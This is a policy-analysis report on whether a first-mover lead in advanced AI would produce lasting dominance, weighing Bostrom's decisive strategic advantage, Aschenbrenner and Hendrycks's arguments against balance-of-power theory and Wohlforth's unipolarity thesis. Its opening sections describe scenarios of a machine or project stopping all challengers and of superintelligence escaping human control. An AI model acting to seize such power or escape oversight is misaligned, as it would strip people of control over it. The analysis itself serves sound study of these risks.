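# Would a decisive lead in advanced AI last, or provoke other states to balance against it?

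## The claim that the first to advanced AI will dominate

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a main field of competition between states, especially the United States and China. Many officials, executives and writers describe this competition as a race in which the first state to build AI far more capable than people will gain so much power that no rival can catch up or resist. Scholars of international relations have long had a reason to doubt this, because states have often armed or allied against a much stronger power. Others in the field, most notably William Wohlforth, argue that a state can get so far ahead that no serious opposition forms. The dispute over an AI lead depends on how states behave, and also on facts about the technology that neither side considered when developing its theory.

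The claim involves two kinds of AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A single system that could do the work of both an excellent tax lawyer and an excellent chemist would be a clear example. Superintelligence would go well beyond that, outperforming people in weapons design, diplomacy and AI research by the kind of margin that chess programs have only in chess.

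"Superintelligence" is also used more loosely in Washington. In a post of 28 November, Donald Trump (2026) recommended "Super Intelligence" as a more accurate name for artificial intelligence in general. The White House's *Lead the World in SI*, a national strategy on current AI, appears to use "SI" in the same way. This report uses "superintelligence" in its technical sense.

### The claim at its strongest

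The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the main terms for this claim in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination" and keep it. Its holder could then form a singleton, a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. Bostrom argues that rapid progress makes this possible. If AI takes over the research that produces better AI, each improvement speeds up the next, causing an intelligence explosion. A machine that reaches strong superintelligence months before any other may then have time to stop its potential challengers permanently. The leader in this account is a project or a machine, which may or may not be under a government's control.

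In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group led by Katja Grace (2014) discussed how one project could outweigh the rest of the world. One rough estimate was that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output (a billion times 10,000 is ten trillion dollars), and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that a project would not need to outproduce the world if it could overpower the world's armies. Christiano thought the most realistic route was a sudden change in which resources are valuable. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might find itself holding 90 percent after a drastic revaluation,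 such as of the capacity to do AI research. He thought the change would have to be fast and surprise most people to have much effect.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The free world must prevail* (2024) applied the argument to states. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagines billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human ones, who compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. If military technology advances ten years for every calendar year, a state two or three years ahead has the same 20-to-30-year lead. In a rapid intelligence explosion, Aschenbrenner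 adds, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

The economic half of the argument depends on compound growth. Aschenbrenner thinks the economy could plausibly grow by tens of percent a year once robots do the labour. An economy that grows 30 percent a year multiplies its output almost fourteenfold in a decade, while one that grows 3 percent a year adds about a third.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a large technological gap can decide a battle between armies. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument, because the coalition had already built its weapons, trained its crews and spent months moving them to the Gulf, and Iraq had neither nuclear arms nor an ally willing to fight for it. Aschenbrenner answers some of these objections by forecasting that robot factories would build weapons in quantity, and that better sensors, drones and missile defence would defeat even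 a nuclear deterrent. The war is not evidence for those forecasts. Aschenbrenner also does not assume that the United States will lead. In this account, China could build more power plants and data centres than the United States and steal the algorithms, or steal a finished model.

A year later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) carried the argument furthest into national security circles. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure in one attack. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject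 to the holder's will. They compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. But they expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain a strategic monopoly, a prospect they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

In Grace's reading group, one participant took the conquests by Cortés and Pizarro as proof that a few hundred men with better technology could bring down empires of millions. Others replied that European diseases did much of the killing and that local rebels joined the Spaniards in large numbers. The rebels matter most to the question of balancing, because Spanish weapons would have been much less decisive if the Aztecs' neighbours and subjects had united against Cortés.

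*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups such views under the name "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage over the rest can only grow. The leader uses that advantage to build new weapons and defences, then stops all other AI programmes by threat or force. Believers in dominance assume that the leader can keep control of its own superintelligence, an assumption rejected by those who expect AI to escape human control. In a gentler version quoted in the paper, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, hopes that democracies could turn superior AI into a "durable advantage" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a lasting form of the position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

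### From essays to governments

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. In July 2025 the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) promised "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance". By September 2026 the idea had become a presidential slogan. A reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, a day after Amodei had called for it to do so. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues quote the slogan in capitals, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

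The claim leaves out what the first to advanced AI would gain and how long its dominance would last. Dominance could mean larger export earnings, a stronger army or rule over the world, and different policies would make sense in each case. Rendall and colleagues judge that China's government does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence.

### Four links

A lead here means the gap between the most advanced AI developer or state and the next one. Observers can measure it by how many months behind the second is or by how much more capable the leader is. A lead results in dominance only if four conditions hold.

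1. The lead lasts, in spite of imitation, theft and heavy spending by rivals.
2. It converts into military and economic power.
3. Other states cannot offset that power, or choose not to.
4. The leader can use its advantage in time, before the lead shrinks or a rival strikes.

Each link in the argument can hold while another fails, so the sections below test them separately. If, for illustration, each link had a 70 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time. Someone who expects an extreme intelligence explosion can fairly reply that it would raise all four probabilities towards 100 percent, and much of the disagreement is about whether such an explosion is likely.

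How long a lead must last depends on how quickly a state can use it. A six-month lead is ample for a state that needs three months to disarm its rival, but nearly useless for one that needs five years to build the necessary drones.

Sceptics usually dispute that a lead would last and that it would go unopposed. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, from the research group AI Impacts, begins by paraphrasing their case that no single project will produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, that techniques will spread through trade and theft, and that coalitions will counterbalance whoever is in front. It nonetheless argues that gradual progress (a "soft takeoff") can give one actor a decisive advantage.

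Converting a lead in AI into national power is also complicated because companies hold the lead. A state may host the leading laboratory and still have to bargain for what it makes. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal compares about $3.3 billion of American federal spending on nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. After a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while its model was supporting American operations in Iran.

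### The vocabulary of power and opposition

Polarity is the number of states at the top of the distribution of power. Europe in 1914 was multipolar, with several great powers of comparable weight, and the Cold War was bipolar. Unipolarity is a distribution in which one state is so far ahead that no other state or feasible coalition can counterbalance it. The usual example is the United States after 1991. Segal, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, calls the present AI world bipolar. But by his figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent. All other countries combined, including China, had a third of the American total. Power depends on more than computing, so these shares do not settle whether other states could resist the United States.

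States can respond to a stronger state in several ways, and Europe's response to Nazi Germany includes examples of each. Internal balancing means building up one's own power, as Britain did when it rearmed in the late 1930s. External balancing means forming alliances, as Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States did in 1941. Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger state, as Italy did in June 1940, when France was visibly losing. Buck-passing means leaving others to oppose the stronger state, as Stalin did in August 1939 when he signed a pact with Hitler and let Britain and France do the fighting.

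A state can be far ahead of others without being obeyed. Unipolarity is durable if it lasts for decades despite active efforts to end it, even without peace. In 2006, the United States had no military equal, yet North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. Domination means compelling others, which is harder but may require a shorter lead. Bostrom's leader needs only months, provided it uses them to ensure that no challenger ever arises. The fact that American power outlasted predictions of its decline is therefore evidence about whether unipolarity is durable, but it is little help in judging whether a leader could dominate.

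### What foreign policy experts expect

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a CFR survey conducted from 30 April to 16 June 2026, with 362 responses. Respondents used a scale from 0 to 100 to show how widely they expected the ability to build frontier AI, the most advanced AI of the day, to have spread by 2035. Some 46 percent expected it to stay concentrated and 54 percent expected it to spread. Only 10 percent chose a score from 40 to 60. More than 60 percent said that a government takeover of a leading laboratory, or a serious accident, would concentrate the capability, and more than 65 percent said that a major open-source release would spread it.

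The sample was far from representative of the world's experts. CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and those of a network of partner institutes, and 84 percent of those who gave a location were in North America. On international relations, 73 percent rated themselves four or five out of five, while 39 percent did so on the technical side of AI. Only 32 percent of respondents aged 65 and over expected concentration, compared with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. The published breakdown implies that about 57 percent of respondents aged 35 to 64 expected concentration, so the narrow majority for spread came from the oldest group.

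Even the answer "concentrated" is weaker than the claim that the first to advanced AI will dominate. The survey defined "concentrated" as two or three actors able to build frontier systems, and its slider had no position for only one.

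## Balance-of-power theory: why a dominant state should meet opposition

The idea that the first state to reach advanced AI could dominate the rest conflicts with balance-of-power theory, one of the best-known theories in international relations. Its proponents expect other states to resist one that nears hegemony, or dominance over the others. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, quote the political scientist Jack Levy's summary of the theory's core claim that hegemonies do not form among many states because "perceived threats of hegemony over the system generate balancing behavior".

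Balance-of-power theory claims that states will oppose a dominant state and that their opposition will restore a balance. Austria and Russia fought Napoleon in 1805 and lost at Austerlitz, and a larger coalition beat him in 1813 and 1814. States opposed him both times, but only the later coalition restored a balance. A state leading in AI could likewise face determined opposition and still keep its lead.

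### From anarchy to alliances

Balance-of-power theory starts from the absence of any authority above states, which scholars call anarchy. A citizen whose neighbour attacks him can call the police, but when Russian troops entered Georgia in August 2008, the United Nations Security Council could not stop them because Russia has a veto there. Each state therefore has to provide for its own survival.

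Governments also cannot be certain what other governments intend. Kenneth Waltz, the theorist most closely associated with modern balance-of-power theory, writes in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that "a state cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy". Even if a leader makes a sincere promise, a successor may not keep it. In 2025, an American president proposed that Canada, one of the closest American allies, become the 51st state.

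Because intentions are uncertain and can change, governments plan for what others could do to them. The strongest state could do the most harm, so other governments fear it most. They can respond with internal balancing, external balancing or both. Kaufman and colleagues note that Waltz also counts imitation as internal balancing, as when a weaker state copies the leader's weapons, technology or institutions. The Soviet Union did this when it built its own atomic bomb.

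In AI, internal balancing would mean building data centres, training models and copying the leader's methods. External balancing, through alliances, is harder to picture. Allies can combine their armies soon after signing a treaty, but combining two models that are each a year behind does not produce an up-to-date one. Allies could pool chips, engineers and money, but this would help them only after a new round of construction and training.

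### Waltz: power alone is enough

In Waltz's version, a dominant state can provoke opposition even when it behaves well. He calls unipolarity "the least durable of international configurations" because dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because weaker states worry about how even a restrained power will behave later. As evidence, he cites the opposition to Charles V of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. He adds that the United States frightens other states even though it means well, and points to its interventions against elected leaders in the Dominican Republic and Chile.

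If Waltz is right, an AI leader could not win acceptance by promising to share the benefits. Dario Amodei hopes that democracies might turn superior AI into a lasting advantage, but other states would see this as a plan to subordinate them permanently, whatever the democracies intended. It also would not matter much that the lead consisted of software. Waltz treats even nuclear weapons as a change within the system of states, because they left every state responsible for its own safety.

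Bostrom's singleton, a world with one effective decision-maker, would no longer be anarchic, and Waltz says his theory would stop applying once international politics had changed in that way. The theory therefore gives reasons to expect resistance to a state seeking dominance, but it cannot show that nobody will ever achieve it.

Waltz also admits that he cannot say when a new balance will form. He attributes the slow response to American power after 1991 to a shortage of states able to balance against it. The wars against Napoleon and the two world wars each left several great powers, which could soon form a new balance, whereas the Cold War left only one. He thinks the delay will seem very brief to historians.

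His more specific forecasts had mixed results. He expected China to become a great power and thought its economy could grow by 7 to 9 percent a year for another decade or more. It grew by about 10 percent a year in the 2000s. He expected the European Union to count for little in military affairs unless something radical changed, and for two decades that was the case. But he expected Japan's reluctance to own nuclear weapons to fade along with memories of the Second World War, and Japan still has none.

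Waltz's prediction is hard to refute because it has no date and because he denies that states must balance most of the time. He calls it a "numerical fallacy" to reject the theory by counting cases of balancing and bandwagoning, since he predicts only that major states tend strongly to balance "when they have to". That position is defensible when explaining five centuries of European history, but it is much less useful for judging an AI lead, because a balance that returns after 30 years would not help states that the leader had disarmed in the first year.

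### Walt: threat counts as well as power

A theory based on power alone has trouble explaining Cold War alliances. The United States was richer than the Soviet Union, yet Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States. Stephen Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), argued that states balance against threats, which depend on nearness, offensive capability and perceived intentions as well as power. Soviet armies were stationed in the middle of Germany, and the Soviet Union had installed obedient governments across Eastern Europe, while the United States was an ocean away. Walt's main evidence came from alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, where he found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning.

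The same alliance can count as balancing under Walt's theory and as bandwagoning under the systemic version. When Japan works with the United States to resist China, Walt sees balancing against a nearby threat. Kaufman and colleagues use "balancing" only for action meant to check a state that might dominate the whole system, so they would call it bandwagoning when a state allies with the potential hegemon against a regional rival. Some disputes about whether the world is balancing against American power are about which definition to use.

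Each of Walt's factors looks different when the lead is in AI. Distance gives less protection against software, because a cyberweapon can reach Brasília as easily as Ottawa. It still gives some protection against robots and drones, which need bases and fuel. So the more the United States' lead consists of software, the less it can rely on the oceans to make its power look harmless.

Offensive capability is also harder to judge. An armoured division has few peaceful uses, but a model that finds flaws in software can help repair a bank's systems or break into them. Foreign governments will see the same model described as both a commercial product and a weapon.

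Perceived intentions therefore matter more for AI than they did for tanks. When a leader says "whoever wins AI wins," every other government hears that it is going to lose. On Walt's account, a leader who repeats this slogan adds to the opposition, while one who accepted outside inspection or shared access might reduce it. Waltz would expect such restraint to delay opposition briefly at most.

### Layne's forecast and its failure

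Christopher Layne used the theory in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) to predict that new great powers would rise to oppose the United States and that unipolarity would give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010. In 2006, the United States accounted for 46 percent of the world's military spending and China for 4 percent, according to *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009). That year, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, Layne wrote of his own prediction and Waltz's, "Obviously, these predictions were wrong."

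Layne gave three reasons why other states had not balanced against the United States as he had expected. Second-rank powers had felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to oppose it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan were all constrained by internal problems. And states find it harder to balance against an established hegemon than against a rising one. Layne still maintained that his reasoning had been sound, and he thought China's rise might gradually be confirming it.

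China has since risen fast enough that the forecast looks late rather than wrong. Its rise is weaker evidence for Layne's mechanism, since China would have wanted to become rich even without the United States. To confirm his reasoning, one would need to show that fear of American power made China arm more than it otherwise would have. His reasons for the delay are more useful for thinking about AI. States that depend on the leader's chips and models have a motive to stay on good terms with it, but they would do best to oppose it while its lead is still growing. Wohlforth goes further and argues that a large enough lead makes opposition too costly to attempt.

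Layne and others also widened the meaning of balancing. "Soft balancing" means using diplomacy, international law and institutions to restrain the leader. "Economic prebalancing" means closing the economic and technological gap before building up arms, which Layne believes China was doing. His own term, "leash-slipping", describes states that do not fear attack but build up their forces so that they can act independently. Critics whom Kaufman and colleagues cite reply that soft balancing is just a new name for ordinary diplomatic friction.

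The critics have a point, and it matters more for AI. A government might pay for a national model because it fears that Washington will one day cut off access to American ones, which would be close to leash-slipping. But it might also spend the same amount on the same model to please a local company or to serve speakers of its own language. Spending on AI is therefore poor evidence of balancing without evidence of the motive.

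### Why states fail to balance

Opposing a dominant state benefits every state that wants to stay independent, including those that contribute nothing. Suppose a new laboratory would break an AI leader's monopoly at a cost of $30 billion a year, and ten countries would each gain $10 billion a year from it. Together they would gain $100 billion a year for $30 billion, but a country that paid for the laboratory alone would lose $20 billion a year, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. This is buck-passing, an example of what economists call a collective action problem.

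Being close to a military threat sometimes keeps states from leaving resistance to others. Kaufman and colleagues explain that a potential hegemon's neighbours are the most likely to resist, since they will be its first victims and can defend their own ground fairly cheaply, while distant states must pay to move their forces. An AI leader has no such front line. Where no country is clearly the first target, states may be more tempted to let others do the resisting.

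Some states join the leader instead of opposing it. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) is the standard work on states that do so for gain. Very weak states may join because their resistance would make no difference. Waltz accepts that many of them have no other choice and that some will regret it. A leader can exploit these motives by offering separate deals to states that might otherwise combine against it. In the third century BCE, the Chinese state of Qin used bribes and private bargains to break up several alliances that its six rivals had formed against it. By 221 BCE it had conquered all six.

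Governments can also oppose the wrong state. Around 200 BCE, Rhodes, Pergamon and Athens asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon, whom they saw as the more immediate danger. Rome defeated Philip within a few years, and by 146 BCE it controlled Greece. Kaufman and colleagues describe how efforts to hold back one powerful state can clear the way for another. A country that helped build up Chinese AI to counter American AI, or the reverse, would run the same risk.

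Governments have worse information about rivals' AI than the Greeks had about rivals' armies. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show what a model can do or whether a laboratory has a better one it has not released. A government that underestimates the leader will respond too late, and one that overestimates it may give up.

A government that sees the danger may still be unable to act on it because of domestic politics. Waltz recalls that Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, said he would have lost the next election if he had called for rearmament against Germany in 1935. Reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt some groups within it. For AI, these could include households that pay more for electricity or ministries that lose funding to computing.

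### Tests outside modern Europe

Most of the evidence for the theory comes from modern Europe, where scholars also developed it. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth therefore assembled eight new case studies of other state systems. The cases included Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The contributors examined results and behaviour separately, so a case in which states tried to balance and failed could still partly support the theory.

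Case after case ended in hegemony. In the journal article *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) concluded that the project's findings contradict any theory in which state systems tend towards balance. Europe looks like the exception. Some of the hierarchies also lasted a long time, and the subordinate states accepted them fairly willingly. Korea and Vietnam recognised Chinese superiority for centuries, and David Kang, who wrote the East Asian chapter, explains this by trade and shared ideas about rank as well as by Chinese strength.

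Eight cases are a small sample, and the editors did not choose them at random. The same book includes a broader count of more than 40 state systems over 7,500 years, summarised in a post by Oxford University Press (2019), which found balanced and unbalanced outcomes about equally common. That count is a better starting point than the case studies or the European record alone, and it removes the presumption that a dominant state must fail. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a Duck of Minerva post summarising its author's review of four books on the subject, similarly concludes that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory. A weak version might be defensible if its supporters stop claiming that balancing reliably produces a balance.

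How far the ancient record applies to AI depends on why balancing failed. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that hegemony is easier to achieve where power is cumulative, meaning that each conquest yields resources for the next. An Assyrian king could turn captured farmland into tribute and soldiers. Modern territory is harder to exploit, which favours the defenders. If a leading AI system sped up the development of its successor, power would also be cumulative, but without the need for conquest.

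The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe's balance of power survived because powers at its edges, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly entered the contest against the strongest state in the centre. Today's state system covers the whole world, so no outside power is left to join, and any counterweight to an AI leader would have to come from states already in the competition.

### Armies provoke coalitions more than navies do

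Jack Levy and William Thompson explain the weak opposition to the United States differently, arguing that balancing depends on the kind of power a state holds. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) they compared alliances in Europe with alliances in the wider maritime system over the last five centuries. Coalitions often formed against the leading power in Europe but much more rarely against the leading sea power. As sea power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with it.

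The explanation is what each kind of force can do to other states. In a passage from their article, reprinted on the blog American Power in 2010, Levy and Thompson argue that large armies can seize territory, depose governments and impose new political systems. Sea powers mostly want markets. They have smaller armies, often supply services that others value, such as safe shipping, and can be useful allies against a threatening neighbour. Levy and Thompson quote Norman Angell, who wrote in 1915 that "'marinism' does not encroach on social and political freedom and militarism does".

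Only a few states have been the leading sea power in the past 500 years, so the record is thin, and it has exceptions. France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought Britain during the American War of Independence, while Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed a league to resist British interference with neutral shipping. Angell was also writing only about relations among the great powers, and Britain restricted the political freedom of the Indians and Egyptians it ruled.

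An AI lead could resemble either kind of power. If it mainly brings the leader higher exports, cheaper services and control over technical standards, it is closest to British commerce in the nineteenth century, and Levy and Thompson's evidence suggests that other states would complain but keep trading. If it allows the leader to shut down a country's power grid or disable its nuclear forces, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine, it threatens a government's survival as directly as an army would. The leader might have both kinds of power at once, and foreign governments would then have to decide whether the company selling them office software was also a threat to their independence.

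In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), Levy and Thompson noted that great powers had systematically opposed land powers that approached hegemony in Europe, but not weaker leading land powers. European states had time to wait because armies needed years to overrun the continent. If an AI lead grew from tolerable to overwhelming within months, states that waited until the leader neared dominance would have little time to respond.

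The leader's closest competitor may not wait to oppose it. Levy and Thompson observe that sea powers threatened one another more than they threatened the land powers. England, a rising naval and trading state, fought three wars between 1652 and 1674 against the Dutch Republic, then the leading sea power. By the same logic, China, which has the second-largest stock of AI computing power, has more reason to oppose an American lead than Brazil or France does.

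## Wohlforth's argument that unipolarity can last

Most scholars in the 1990s, including Waltz and Layne, expected American primacy to be brief. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that it was both durable and peaceful, and that for many decades no state would be able to challenge the United States in any of the basic elements of power. He accepted that a dominant state makes other governments uneasy, but argued that they would do little about it once that state was far enough ahead.

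Wohlforth thought resistance would grow with the leader's power only up to a point and then fall away, because governments do not enter a contest they expect to lose. Waltz and Layne expected it to keep growing. A state with nine-tenths of the leader's strength might win an arms race, but a state with one-tenth would strain its budget, risk its trade with the leader and still be far behind. It would also attract what Wohlforth calls the "focused enmity" of the United States. He therefore expected second-rank states to side with the leader as long as opposing it would do them too much harm.

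Wohlforth considered three ways unipolarity might end. Other states could ally against the United States, a region such as Europe could merge into a single power, or a rival's economy could grow faster. He thought none of these was likely to produce an equal soon. He thought the greater danger was that the United States would lose interest in the rest of the world.

### The premises and their figures

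Wohlforth and his Dartmouth College colleague Stephen Brooks later put figures to the argument in *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002). They wrote that the United States was about to spend more on defence in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, and that this cost it only 3.5 percent of its output. Its economy was twice the size of Japan's, then the second largest. Nuno Monteiro notes in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) that British planners, at the height of Britain's power, wanted a navy only as strong as the next two combined, whereas the American fleet is larger than those of the 17 other countries with ocean-going navies put together.

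The lead also had to cover every kind of power, because rivals can offset a narrower one. After Napoleon's defeat Britain led the world in trade and at sea, but France and Russia both had larger armies and spent more on them. In the early 1870s Britain produced 24 percent of the output of the six leading powers, and the United States produced as much. In the late 1940s the United States was far richer than the Soviet Union and stronger in the air, but the Red Army could have overrun much of Europe. Brooks and Wohlforth found no such gap in the American lead in 2002. American spending on research and development nearly equalled that of the next seven richest countries combined, and its military research budget was three times that of the next six powers combined.

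Wohlforth's argument also relies on geography. The United States has oceans on two sides and weak, friendly neighbours on the others, so it is hard to attack and seems less likely to invade anyone. The states that provoked great coalitions, such as Habsburg Spain and Napoleonic France, were land powers in the middle of Europe.

The same geography works against challengers. China, Russia, Japan and Germany are close to one another, and none of them can arm against the United States without first frightening the others. If China built a navy to match the American one, Japan and India would feel threatened long before the United States did, and they would arm themselves and ask Washington for help. The United States can therefore stay dominant with a smaller lead than it would need if its rivals trusted each other.

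Brooks and Wohlforth added that American dominance was already the status quo. They knew of several coalitions that had stopped a hegemon from emerging, but none that had overthrown an established one. Assyria is a possible counterexample, since it had dominated the Near East for more than a century when its former subjects, the Babylonians, joined the Medes and sacked its capital, Nineveh, in 612 BCE. But civil war had already weakened Assyria, so the case is also consistent with Wohlforth's view that a hegemon's own conduct is the main danger to it.

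### How large a lead is out of reach

Some simple arithmetic, which is an illustration and not Wohlforth's own, shows how these premises work together. Let L be the leader's share of the world's power and S the share of everyone else, so that S = 1 − L. Let e be the fraction of their combined power that allies can actually bring to bear. If e is 1 they act as one state, and if it is 0.6 they lose 40 percent to duplicated effort, quarrels and mistrust. A coalition can balance the leader when

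e × S ≥ L.

Replacing S with 1 − L and rearranging gives L ≤ e / (1 + e). With e = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5 percent. At that share, the rivals hold 62.5 percent, and 60 percent of 62.5 is 37.5. If the leader's share is any larger, the rivals cannot match it.

| Pooling efficiency (e) | Leader is out of reach above | Power the others need, as a multiple of the leader's |
|---|---|---|
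| 1.0 | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 28.6% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 5.0 |

Wohlforth's first two premises are about L. Neighbours' fear of each other reduces e, as does the cost of sending forces across an ocean. So a leader can become safer without gaining any power if its rivals come to trust each other less.

The table assumes that everyone outside the leading state joins the coalition, which never happens. Suppose the leader has 30 percent, its friends and neutral states have 25 percent, and the remaining 45 percent forms a coalition with e = 0.6. The coalition can use only 27 percent, so the leader is safe even though its share is well below the table's threshold of 37.5 percent. This is why Brooks and Wohlforth put so much weight on American alliances.

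The result also depends on how power is measured. The United States accounted for 46 percent of world military spending in 2006, so by that measure the rest of the world would have needed an e of at least 0.85, even if every American ally had changed sides. The American share of world output is about a quarter, and by that measure an e of 0.33 would be enough. There is no agreed way to measure e, and the formula ignores nuclear weapons, which let a weak state deter a strong one without matching it.

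### From "any measure" to the right measures

In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth gave their survey of American power the heading "pick a measure, any measure". China's growth made that claim untenable, so they revised their argument. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016) they complained that counting poles encourages people to think that either everything has changed or nothing has. They placed China in a class of its own, above Germany, Japan and Russia but far below the United States.

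They argued that China would take much longer to catch up than earlier rising powers had, because it started from a lower technological level relative to the leader and faced a larger military gap. Most importantly, modern weapons are so complex that a country with a large economy can no longer build a first-rate military within a few years. Dartmouth's summary of their 2016 essay, *The Once and Future Superpower*, quotes their conclusion that it is "harder than ever for rising powers to rise and established ones to fall".

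Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, described the distribution of power as "partial unipolarity". They counted 13 kinds of military system that support control of the air, space and the open sea, such as nuclear submarines, aircraft carriers and heavy transport planes. China had less than 20 percent of the American level in all but five of them, and more than a third in only two kinds, military satellites and the combined category of cruisers and destroyers. American firms took 53 percent of the world's profits in high-technology industries, while Chinese firms took 6 percent. In 2021, foreigners paid the United States $125 billion for the use of its intellectual property, while China received almost $12 billion.

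The trend in one of these figures is less favorable to the argument than its level. China's receipts from intellectual property grew roughly twelvefold in seven years, from below $1 billion in 2014. Profits and royalties also favor countries whose firms own famous brands and patents, and they are a weaker measure of the capacity to build ships or drones in quantity, where China is strong.

The 2023 article also explains why China cannot grow by conquest as Nazi Germany did. In 1939 and 1940 Germany seized Czechoslovakia, Poland, Belgium, the Netherlands and France, whose combined economies were about as large as its own. Taiwan's economy is less than 5 percent the size of China's, and its chip factories depend on skilled staff who could flee and on supplies that a war would cut off.

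### Decline without balancing

A leader can lose its position even if nobody sets out to oppose it, because its rivals may grow faster. Layne (1997), in *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing*, expected the American strategy of dominance to last "perhaps another decade" before relative decline and the rise of new great powers made it too costly and too risky, especially as American promises to defend distant allies became less believable. Charles Kupchan (2002), in *Hollow Hegemony or Stable Multipolarity?*, expected unipolarity to end within a decade or two, as Europe grew stronger and Americans tired of protecting other countries. He thought the United States would give up its leadership reluctantly instead of fighting to keep it.

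The economic half of this objection has held up well. Kupchan put China's economy in 1999 at less than a twelfth the size of the American one. By 2023 it was about 72 percent as large ($19.4 trillion against $26.9 trillion, according to the International Monetary Fund). In about 2002, China's intelligence agency forecast that the country would have between slightly more than a third and slightly more than half of America's overall capabilities by 2020. That forecast looks too low for output and too high for most of the 13 military systems.

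Brooks and Wohlforth reply that output is the wrong measure, since China would need decades to turn its wealth into global military reach. This is a stronger objection to Layne's dates than to his reasoning, because a state that falls behind in output eventually has less to spend on everything else, even if the process is slow. Brooks and Wohlforth also doubt China's growth figures, citing an estimate from night-time satellite images that its growth has been about a third lower than officially reported.

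### War under unipolarity, and the part played by nuclear weapons

Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, accepted that the world was unipolar but not that it was peaceful. In *Unrest Assured* (2011/12) he counted four wars between the United States and other states after 1989, over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since 1989. Those 22 years made up less than 10 percent of American history but more than 25 percent of the country's time at war.

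He explained this by dividing the other states into major powers, which can deter the leader, and minor powers, which cannot. Every nuclear-armed state, even North Korea, counts as a major power. A minor power that quarrels with the leader has no other great power to protect it. It can give in, or try to build its own deterrent and risk the attack it fears. If the leader withdraws from the world instead, other states are more likely to fight each other.

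Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, conceded that his earlier argument had covered only conflict among major powers and had left out the American decision to provide security in important regions. But he maintained that the period since 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of deaths or the risk to any one person. He said Monteiro's percentages were a convoluted way of describing Iraq and Afghanistan. Wohlforth's comparison was correct at the time, a decade before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Neither Iraq nor Afghanistan could have replaced the United States, so Monteiro's wars are not evidence that unipolarity is fragile. They do show that a small state without a powerful ally is vulnerable to attack.

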